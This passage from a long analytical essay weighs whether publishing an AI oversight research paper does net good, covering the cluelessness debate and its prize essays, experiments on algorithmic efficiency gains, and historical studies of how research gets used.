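DiGiovanni applies the method to working on a particular AI safety research agenda. The work is meant to reduce the risk from AI, but it might also accelerate capabilities, make AI companies complacent, or draw in people who would have reduced the risk more effectively by other means. He sorts possible futures into four categories and gives ranges for how much the work changes the probability of each category and for how much each is worth.

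| Outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AIs that disempower humans lock in their values, then colonise space | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: relatively benevolent humans do so | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: relatively malevolent humans do so | Whatever makes the four changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: everything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

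The value of the work is the sum of each change in probability multiplied by the value of that outcome. In his first setting, the work makes Rogue 0.020 less likely and makes Benevolent 0.010, Other 0.009 and Malevolent 0.001 more likely. With values of 0.7, 2.0, 0 and −0.2 respectively, the total is

−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 2.0 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = +0.0058

He then changes the value of Benevolent to 0.2, which is also within its range, and the total falls to −0.0122. The total also changes sign in two more pairs of settings, for other reasons.

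| What differs between the two settings | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent is worth 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work lowers or raises the chance of Rogue by 0.005, with Other making up the difference | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The probability taken from Rogue goes entirely to Benevolent, or mostly to Other | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni says the exact numbers are "pulled out of thin air". They illustrate how the sign can change when nobody has grounds for more precise figures.

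In the middle pair, Rogue has a value of 0 in both settings, so making it more likely doesn't directly lower the total. The total falls because Other, which has a value of 0.5, loses another 0.010 of probability. If that probability came from Malevolent instead, whose value here is −0.1, the total would rise to +0.0015, even though a rogue AI had become more likely. To know the sign of the total, the analyst has to know which futures become less likely as well as which become more likely.

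In the last pair, the work makes Rogue 0.002 less likely, and Rogue, Benevolent and Other are worth 0.1, 0.6 and −0.2. If a fraction *f* of that probability goes to Benevolent and the rest goes to Other, the total effect is 0.002 × (0.8*f* − 0.3), which is positive when *f* is above 0.375 and negative when it is below. DiGiovanni's two settings have *f* at 1 and at 0.2. Someone who accepted the three values and had good grounds for thinking that at least half of the probability goes to Benevolent could rule out the negative result.

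The conclusion depends heavily on the ranges. Suppose Rogue is worth at most 0.5, Benevolent is worth at least 0.6, and the work only moves probability from Rogue to Benevolent. Then the work has positive value at every setting. DiGiovanni answers that if his ranges look arbitrary, a narrower guess would be even more arbitrary. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to replace the range with a single number, but a weaker one to someone who proposes a different endpoint. Starting the value of Benevolent at 0.6 is no more arbitrary than starting it at 0.2, and anyone can make a sign indeterminate by widening a range enough. The worked case therefore shows how indeterminacy can arise, but the evidence that it does has to come from the earlier arguments about coarse hypotheses and biased sampling.

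Some of the ranges are easier to narrow than others. To help estimate the changes in probability, researchers could study whether companies that adopt a safety method become complacent elsewhere. It is much harder to see what evidence would show whether a future run by benevolent humans is worth twice as much as one run by rogue AIs, or a fifth as much.

### Objections to the argument

Several people have suggested that unknown consequences cancel out, as Greaves argued for the effects of changing who gets born. DiGiovanni objects to extending this argument to everything nobody has thought of, because discovering one new consequence should change what we believe about the rest, which breaks the symmetry that the argument relies on. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that this would be good news, since information about the direction of our errors lets us correct them. DiGiovanni answered that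 the information points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear.

His objection needs that second step because a belief can be reasonable even if new evidence would change it. Someone can reasonably give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads while knowing that a hundred tosses would change their estimate. The symmetry assumption is doubtful only if we already have evidence about which kinds of consideration people miss. Effective altruists have discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, which is some evidence of this kind, but it doesn't show how often such reversals happen or in which direction they tend to go.

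Another reply is that our intuitions only need to be slightly better than chance. Lewis points to forecasters' better-than-chance record on hard geopolitical questions and thinks a similar process can give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions are better. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences correlate with the truth, since nobody finds out the totals. Being right more often than not also isn't enough. An adviser who is right 51% of the time is worth following if a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, but if a mistake does 10% more harm than that, the expected value of following the adviser is 0.51 − 0.49 × 1.1 = −0.029. The team would need to know that its intuitions don't fail most often when the stakes are highest.

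Thorstad and Mogensen proposed in 2020 that clueless people can reasonably decide by heuristics, simple procedures that may ignore most long-run effects. They distinguish whether a way of deciding is rational from whether the option it selects is best. DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic gives no impartial reason to prefer an option unless there is some reason to think it tracks expected consequences. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The oversight team might sensibly adopt a rule such as "publish the safety method and keep the saving private", and that may be enough to make its immediate decisions, but it would still have no estimate of the paper's effects.

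Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill dispute the width of the range. In a 2021 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable representor contains a probability function on which efforts to mitigate AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how such efforts might backfire. Neither side can derive the correct width from the evidence, but Greaves and MacAskill's claim is harder to defend. They have to rule out every function on which the work does little or no good, while DiGiovanni needs only one reasonable function on which it does harm. Still, a possible route to harm isn't enough, because the function must make that harm likely and bad enough to outweigh the benefits.

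Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk, has suggested that the argument proves too much. People also model everyday decisions imprecisely and overlook things, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about what to have for lunch. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, and that cluelessness begins where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in a coarse model. He trusts intuition where people understand the mechanisms deeply and have succeeded consistently in similar situations, and he thinks impartial altruists have neither advantage. His reply is reasonable, but he doesn't say where the threshold lies. It also means that the case for cluelessness has to be made separately for each kind of decision, because understanding and experience vary so much between them.

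### A competition to refute it

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, invited people to attack the argument. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered ordinary prizes for the best essays and up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. The competition drew 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reported that the judges had not significantly changed their minds and had decided not to award the large prize. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key points in the argument. Their verdict shows how the essays struck well-informed defenders of cluelessness, but it isn't an independent test.

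Thornley (2026) won first prize for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they still rule out some actions. An action is "nowhere-optimal" if no probability function in the representor gives it the highest expected value. Under standard assumptions, some random mixture of other actions then has a higher expected value on every function.

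For example, suppose you can choose $40 for certain, $100 if some claim is true, or $100 if it is false, and you can only say that the claim's probability is between 10% and 90%. Each gamble has an expected value between $10 and $90, so neither clearly beats the $40. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, the expected value is $50 whatever the claim's probability. Taking the $40 is therefore a mistake, even if you are clueless about the claim.

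The same thing could happen to the oversight team. Suppose waiting a year were worth +0.2 on the optimistic function and −0.3 on the pessimistic one. Tossing a coin between publishing now and withholding would be worth +0.25 and −0.25, which is better than waiting on both functions. With the original figures for waiting, +0.2 and −0.1, no coin toss beats waiting on both functions, however biased the coin. Waiting is the best option for someone whose credences lie halfway between the two functions, because it is then worth +0.05 and the alternatives are worth 0.

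Nowhere-optimal actions are hard to spot in practice. Thornley suggested comparing an action with close variants, such as a $5.00 donation with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. If ideal reflection could never favour the $5.00 donation over both, he took it to be nowhere-optimal. A commenter pointed out that failing to beat the neighbouring amounts is different from being worse than them, and Thornley appears to accept that the test doesn't work. He proposes asking instead whether ideal reflection could lead you to judge the action at least joint best, which he grants is much harder to apply.

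Aldred and Tremlett published the results with Clifton's reservation that being best on one function is weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company, for example, might be the best choice on one function and terrible on another. If its assumptions hold, Thornley's argument refutes the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified, but it is little help to the team in judging whether the paper is good on balance.

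Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, proposes that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas subtracts the midpoint of one option's range from the midpoint of the other's, then divides the result by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the oversight paper, the range for waiting a year is −0.1 to +0.2, with a midpoint of 0.05 and a half-width of 0.15. Withholding is exactly 0, so the degree of preference for waiting is 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33. If the low end for waiting is −0.2 instead, the degree is 0. Clifton mainly worries about this dependence on the edges of the representor, which he considers "hopelessly fuzzy".

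In the shortlisted essay *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) considers a more pragmatic response to the argument for cluelessness. If the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose anything, so we may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons for acting, and that a sound argument for cluelessness would be a strong case for following those instead.

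### Counting only what can be weighed

The other second prize went to a defence of bracketing, a theory that Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé put forward in 2025. Under bracketing, you base a decision on the consequences you aren't clueless about and set the rest aside. You first divide the world into units, such as people or regions of space and time. Aldred and Tremlett's results post describes two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, you judge which option is better for each unit separately, ignore the units where the answer is unclear, and add up the others. In top-down bracketing, you look for the largest group of units for which it is clear which option is better when their effects are combined.

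The bottom-up and top-down versions can disagree. Suppose option A is worse than option B for Ann by 1. A is better for Bob by *x*, which could be anywhere from −10 to +10, and better for Carol by 5 − *x*. The effects on Bob and Carol are each unclear, so we should choose B under the bottom-up version, which counts only the effect on Ann. But Bob and Carol together gain 5 from A whatever *x* is, so the total gain for all three is 4, and we should choose A under the top-down version. The prizewinning essay, published under the name Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people, though critics might object that this version leaves out Bob and Carol, who are also individuals.

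Bracketing would let the oversight team count benefits to people who use AI systems in the next few years and whom the method protects from errors. The team would also have to count any clear near-term harms, such as money lost by a company whose competitor can now train more cheaply. If the team can't tell whether an earlier milestone is good or bad for any given person, alive now or born later, then under the bottom-up version it ignores the effect of the date shift on all of them. It would then decide without considering the consequence that people argue about most. The team would have to consider that consequence again if it found good evidence that, say, people alive today are better off with a later date.

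Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. In the invented table below, each "unknown" is a separate quantity that could be anywhere from −3 to +3.

| Option | Value for group 1 | Value for group 2 | Value for group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 1 | Unknown | 0 |
| Publish in a year | 0 | 1 | Unknown |
| Withhold | Unknown | 0 | 1 |

When the team compares publishing now with publishing in a year, the answer is clear only for group 1, and it favours publishing now. Between publishing in a year and withholding, the answer is clear only for group 2, and it favours publishing in a year. Between withholding and publishing now, it is clear only for group 3, and it favours withholding. Combining the groups doesn't help, because every combination includes an unknown large enough to change the sign of the total. Whatever the team chooses, bracketing ranks another option higher, because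 each comparison ignores different groups.

The choice of units causes more problems. Mogensen noted that bracketing's verdicts depend on how we identify people across possible futures, which matters a great deal when an act changes who gets born. DiGiovanni, who helped develop bracketing, doubts that its best-motivated versions will guide action. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, and we are clueless about the balance. Bracketing is also a rule for deciding which consequences to count, so it can't be used to estimate the ones it leaves out.

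### The total and the date

Someone could accept DiGiovanni's whole argument and still estimate how many days the oversight paper shifts the date of a milestone, because that estimate doesn't require comparing the value of different futures. His argument is about total value, and estimating that requires comparing a future run by benevolent humans with one run by rogue AIs, and both with futures nobody has imagined.

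DiGiovanni himself allows people to trust their judgement on a smaller scale, where they understand the mechanisms and have succeeded consistently in similar situations. People can investigate whether they meet those conditions for AI timelines by measuring what a technique saves and looking up how quickly developers adopted earlier ones. Unawareness still applies, since the paper might inspire a company or provoke a regulation that nobody foresaw. But such surprises can affect timelines only by changing things like money, chips, people, ideas or the rules developers work under, and researchers can check how much earlier papers changed these.

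Even if we could estimate how much the paper shifted the milestone's date, we would still not know the paper's total effect. The shift might be less than an hour, yet the oversight method could still prevent a disaster or make a company confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

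## Controlled experiments on what one technique is worth

Any date shift starts with the technical gain, the only link that controlled experiments can test. Researchers have run such experiments on many of the best-known improvements to language models. Others have used public records to estimate the combined savings from all the improvements. The gains measured individually fall far short of that total, and the reasons for the gap also make it hard to estimate how much any one paper contributed.

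### The total to be explained

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they recorded the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text D, the publication date, and the loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a standard text. They then fitted a formula in which the passing of time works like a free increase in both N and D:

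L = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the yearly rates at which algorithms improve. In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They give a wider interval in the conference version, about 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence.

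Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000-fold. The paper calls this extrapolation naive, and its data don't show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Its analysis also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, or reliably estimate any single innovation's contribution, which the paper recommends studying through experiments.

Whitfill (2025) points out another weakness of the formula in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. If companies with better private methods train on less data because they need less, the fit will underestimate how much extra data helps and attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the fit will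 make the opposite error. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation.

Whitfill also has some evidence about which direction is right. The exponent on data, β, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit. The estimated rate of progress is divided by β, so it could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole growth rate, the total would fall from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons, such as the sizes of the models involved. Ho still took the point seriously, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

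Later estimates of the rate of software progress are mostly higher but no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Within a family of models built to the same recipe, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation. Frontier models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra computation didn't explain. Software progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, but the figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on which of three model families is used to estimate the gain from computation.

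*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives 16× to 60× per year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5× from the length of tasks that models can complete. Ho's own best guess is about 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

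The oversight team's 1.5-fold saving equals about four and a half months of progress by the whole field if the rate is 3-fold a year, and about five weeks if it is 60-fold.

### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues started by testing individual techniques, mainly by ablation, which means removing or reverting one component of a system to measure what it contributed. They used a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part with its older equivalent, retuned the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model), and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

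| Older part | Newer part | Gain from the newer part |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the values inside the network after each block | Rescaling them before each block | 1.87 |
| SGD, a simple rule for updating the parameters | AdamW, a rule that adapts to each parameter | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word order | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU, the function applied inside each unit | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
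| Layer normalisation, a rescaling formula | RMSNorm, a simpler one | 1.09 |
| Older schedules for the learning rate | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale together give less than a 10-fold gain. They measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold, even including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

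Some techniques are hard to test on a tiny model, so they took factors from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each word, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces. Multiplying all the factors, measured and borrowed, gives 75.8, which is 290 times smaller than the 22,000. Even 75.8 may be too high, because their own results suggest that the factors shouldn't be multiplied.

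### Credit depends on the rest of the recipe

To test whether the gains from single changes multiply, they built a "retro" transformer with four old parts: the activation function, normalisation, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule. The gains from the single ablations, multiplied together, implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient. The measured gain was 1.33 when they compared the fitted curves for the two designs, and 2.7 when they compared individual training runs. The joint gain over the LSTM was also smaller than the multiplied figure, at 7.9 rather than 21.7.

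In their analogy, a modern car with a Model T engine would perform worse than the Model T did, because the other parts don't fit the engine. Attributing the whole loss to the engine overstates the contribution of better engines, and doing this for every part counts the same progress several times.

Rotary encoding on its own improves efficiency by a factor of 1.44. If we instead divide the joint gain among the four parts in proportion to the logarithms of their single gains, rotary encoding's share is about 1.33 when the joint gain is 2.7, and about 1.09 when the joint gain is 1.33. The same laboratory, using the same small model, could therefore report an efficiency gain of 44%, 33% or 9%. None of these figures is a mistake, because each reflects a different choice about what to hold fixed.

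The oversight team would face the same problem with a developer that already filters its training data. Suppose the oversight method alone gives a gain of 1.5, filtering alone gives 1.4, and the two together give 1.6 because they remove many of the same errors. The paper is then worth 1.5 to a developer that doesn't filter, but only 1.6 / 1.4, or about 1.14, to one that does. To run this test, the team needs to know what frontier developers are doing, and it usually doesn't.

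### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The missing factor of 290 has to come from somewhere, and Gundlach and colleagues looked for it in scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, none above 30 million parameters, on the same text. To the best loss each type reached with each amount of computation, they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run and 1.9 is roughly the loss that no model could get below. A larger α means that extra computation helps more. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

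To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.093/0.067). The transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in C. The reported coefficients, which are rounded, imply that the LSTM needs about 6 times as many operations as the transformer when C is 10^15, 37 times as many at 10^17 and 220 times as many at 10^19.

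They extrapolated this to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers as people trained them in 2020 is worth a factor of 352. Dividing computation better between model size and training text is worth another factor of 3.7, and the changes that don't depend on scale are worth a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

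That leaves a gap of 6.5 to the 22,000, which better data and untested techniques might fill. (The comparison is a little generous, since the 3,360 covers eleven years of progress and the 22,000 covers nine.)

The 352 may be unreliable because it is extrapolated from much smaller runs. According to Ho's newsletter post, the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total ranges from 485 to 35,860 if they keep the curve fixed to the loss they measured at 10^16 operations, and from 17 to 2.16 million if they change the exponent and leave the other coefficient alone.

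They also admit that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. They cite a study of speech models in which transformers also had the steeper scaling curve, but a study of translation that mixed the two kinds of network found little difference. It seems safe to say that the transformers' advantage grew over the range they measured, but its size at the frontier is a guess based on a formula.

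### Why a large effect can look minor at first

The better division of computation between model size and training text is a useful case because it required no new kind of network. A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Under rules published in 2020, most of any increase in computation went to model size. A correction in 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling, shifted much more of it to text. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the factor by which the correction reduces the computation needed. That factor is almost exactly 1 at 10^19 operations, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22.

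Someone who tested the correction at 10^19 would therefore have found no effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, suggests that the mistake lasted for years partly because it made little difference until training runs were huge.

The oversight paper could follow the same pattern. Suppose its method saves only 5% of compute at 10^18 operations, a gain of about 1.05 times, but that multiple grows by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the run. The team would probably dismiss the saving as noise or leave it out of the abstract. At 10^25 operations, the budget Ho and colleagues used for frontier models in 2024, the gain would be about 5 times.

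Gains could also shrink with scale. A gain of 1.5 that shrank by 10% with each tenfold increase in scale would become a loss after four such increases. Shrinking gains seem to be common. Ho's newsletter post quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

The team can partly address this without paying for a frontier run by testing the method at three or four sizes, which would show whether the gain is growing, shrinking or flat. That is much more informative than one careful measurement. The team would still have to extrapolate, and the 25% exercise shows how quickly extrapolations can go wrong.

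### Choosing what to compare with

Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains a bigger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design. They calculate that, measured against LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. After five years, the models would appear 11.5 times as efficient as at the start. Yet they would be twice as efficient as ordinary transformers every year, so measured against that baseline their efficiency would not grow at all.

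A graph of rapid algorithmic progress may reflect a single discovery from 2017 whose benefit grows as budgets rise, so it doesn't prove that anyone is making new discoveries. This matters for aggregate rates, but it matters more for a single paper, because the oversight team will naturally compare its method with whatever baseline it has code for. If frontier developers moved on from that baseline two years ago, the 1.5 may be accurate but they won't gain that improvement.

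The performance level chosen for the comparison has a similar effect. OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that such figures depend heavily on the performance target. An early design can reach an easy target with a bit more computation, so newer algorithms seem to contribute little. It may never reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms.

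The transformer is probably the most studied technique in the field, yet estimates of its efficiency gain still vary widely. Ho and colleagues' statistical fit gives a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They also report a figure of 61 from Hernandez and Brown, who compared the transformer with a 2014 design on English-to-French translation. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352. The comparisons differ in task, scale and baseline, so the figures can differ this much even if all were reported honestly. Since estimates for the transformer differ by more than a factor of 40, a modest method in a safety paper won't have a single value that holds in every setting.

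### How many reported gains survive a fair test

The techniques discussed so far were all successes that developers adopted. A newly published paper hasn't had that success yet, and most papers never do.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed modifications to the transformer in one codebase with one training recipe. They wanted to explain why practitioners still used something close to the original design. They report that many of the modifications brought no improvement. One explanation they offer is that the modifications helped only in the setting where their inventors had tried them.

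*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the exercise with 20 newer proposals and larger models. If none of the 20 worked and each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look good. The study therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests rises. Two modifications passed at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, training with one of those two broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 on all three attempts, each with a different random starting point.

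Gundlach and colleagues found a related pattern in their literature survey. Papers that introduced a technique claimed significantly larger gains for it than later papers reported when they used it as one baseline among several. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers tune their own method until it works and leave competing methods at their default settings.

The measured benefit of an optimizer, the rule for updating a model's parameters, can depend a lot on tuning. Researchers long considered SGD inherently worse than Adam for transformers, and in the ablation experiments it did perform very badly when the model saw more than 128 examples per update. With 64 examples and the other settings that a recent paper recommends, the gap shrank to the 1.67 in the table, so much of Adam's apparent advantage came from running SGD with poor settings.

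The oversight team has less reason to exaggerate its saving than someone promoting a new optimizer, but it is just as likely to have tuned its own method more carefully than the baseline. Before any replication, it would be sensible to put a lot of weight on a gain near 1, less on a gain of 1.5, and only a little on a gain that grows with scale.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, though some people think most of the progress came from it. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, partly because its training data resembles them. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from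 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

In September 2026, Patel and Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment comparing the effects of better data and better model recipes on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on the combinations using between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. Since loss isn't comparable across different texts, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data raised scores by 12.0, and six years of better model recipes raised them by 3.7.

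They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their joint figure fits this description less well. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. Effects can add up in benchmark scores without multiplying in computation, and estimating how much computation a technique saves requires effects that multiply.

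The headline result comes from small models tested on these benchmarks. One collection of text, the Pile, did worse than the 2019 baseline, probably because its medical papers, legal opinions and computer code don't help much with general multiple-choice questions. A coding benchmark might have ranked the collections differently. Patel and Han also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. They think the main achievement of model research was to make huge training runs possible by stopping them from breaking down or running out of memory. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10^19 operations doesn't capture that benefit.

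The result still suggests that a safety team shouldn't assume its paper is harmless just because it doesn't change the network. A good method for finding bad training examples could improve performance more than a clever change of architecture, at least in small models.

### What public experiments leave out

The oversight method works on a model's answers during training, so it probably belongs in post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. None of the experiments above covers those stages. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that work. Ho's newsletter post lists gains of 5 to 30 for individual post-training techniques and about 10 for the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These figures come from rough calculations and comparisons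 of released models. According to the post, companies publish too little about post-training computation to establish a trend.

Companies also keep techniques to themselves. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) announces a recipe that the company says is more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open models. Magic claims to have matched one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the computation. These are the company's own claims, and it has an obvious interest in making them. But if even part of this is true, the public baseline that an outside team would test against is much less efficient than what some developers use, and the team can't find out by how much.

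An experiment can also be used to estimate the cost of the labour that a technique replaces. *Expenditure horizon* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studies the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. A gain of 1.5 times takes about forty such improvements, which would cost around $100,000 at a constant price. The price would rise as the easy improvements were used up, and a frontier developer would also have to pay for much larger test runs. Even if the total were fifty times higher, a large AI company could afford to find the saving itself if the oversight team kept quiet, and much would depend on how long that took.

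## Historical records of use and independent discovery

No laboratory experiment can measure the oversight paper's lead time or its adoption, so anyone estimating them has to look at what happened to earlier research. Citations and engineers' memories provide some evidence of use. There is less evidence of independent discovery, because once a result is public, anyone else working towards it can read it and stop.

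### Tracing weapons back to research

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know what its research money was producing. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 20 systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. Teams of military scientists and engineers searched each system for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked. They asked the people responsible for a component where the idea had come from, interviewed that source, and kept going until they reached the originator. They counted each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, as one "event", and documented 710 events.

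The teams classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected research, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3% of the events, or about two.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). *TRACES* examined the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique that traps molecules in a frozen gas). It concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, meaning research done without an application in mind. About 70% of the events it traced were nonmission research.

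Part of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, while Hindsight excluded everything before 1945. For the Bullpup missile, which went into development in 1954, Hindsight therefore left out any research done more than nine years earlier. The cutoff matters because basic research tends to come early. In the TRACES data, 70% of the nonmission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

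By a rough calculation, a shorter window would have lowered the nonmission share of events in TRACES. If 70 of 100 events were nonmission and the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented pattern, a 20-year window would keep 21 of the 70 and about 19 of the 30, reducing the nonmission share from 70% to 53%. A ten-year window would reduce it to 48%.

That is a big drop, but it is nowhere near 0.3%, so the window can't be the whole explanation. Hindsight also counted only what was new since the previous weapon, which excluded any older science that both generations relied on. TRACES let each team decide which events were nonmission. The two agencies also chose different things to trace, and each study's findings favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for.

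Someone tracing the origins of today's chatbots would face the same choices. They would probably credit engineers at a few companies if their history began in 2017, and would give much more credit to university researchers if it began in the 1980s.

### What the weapons study could not measure

A count of events gives the transistor the same weight as a small improvement to a fuse. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had also wanted an index of the value of research per dollar, but didn't manage to produce one. More than 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system, so any index would have to divide the cost or the value among those systems. A better weapon also typically combined many advances, none of which would have achieved much alone. Gundlach and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to divide the credit for a transformer's efficiency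 among its parts.

Hindsight is more informative about how badly insiders predict what they will use. Before work began on the Lance missile, its developers were told that the science and technology they needed already existed, but 41% of the events that went into Lance happened after development had started. If the people building a missile can't list the research they will need, a safety team is unlikely to do much better at predicting which developers will need its method.

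The study can't provide an adoption rate, though, because the teams examined only research that somebody had used. Those 710 events could have come from 2,000 projects or 200,000, and an estimate of how likely developers are to adopt the oversight method depends on the total number of projects.

The study also produced an incidental finding about lead time. Some important scientific contributions came from people who were not among the recognised experts of the day. In the cases the teams checked, the scientist's peers knew about the approach but disagreed about whether it was worth pursuing, and the scientist had to leave and find new funding. In such cases, a result could have a long lead time even if the whole field knows the idea, because nobody else intends to try it.

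### The same question in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical researchers, thought it was a mistake to apply lessons from weapons to medicine. For *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they had physicians choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine. With the help of consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that the advances had required and picked out 529 key articles. They classed 62% of those articles as basic research, using a generous definition that included studies of clinical problems if the investigator was trying to find the mechanism behind an effect.

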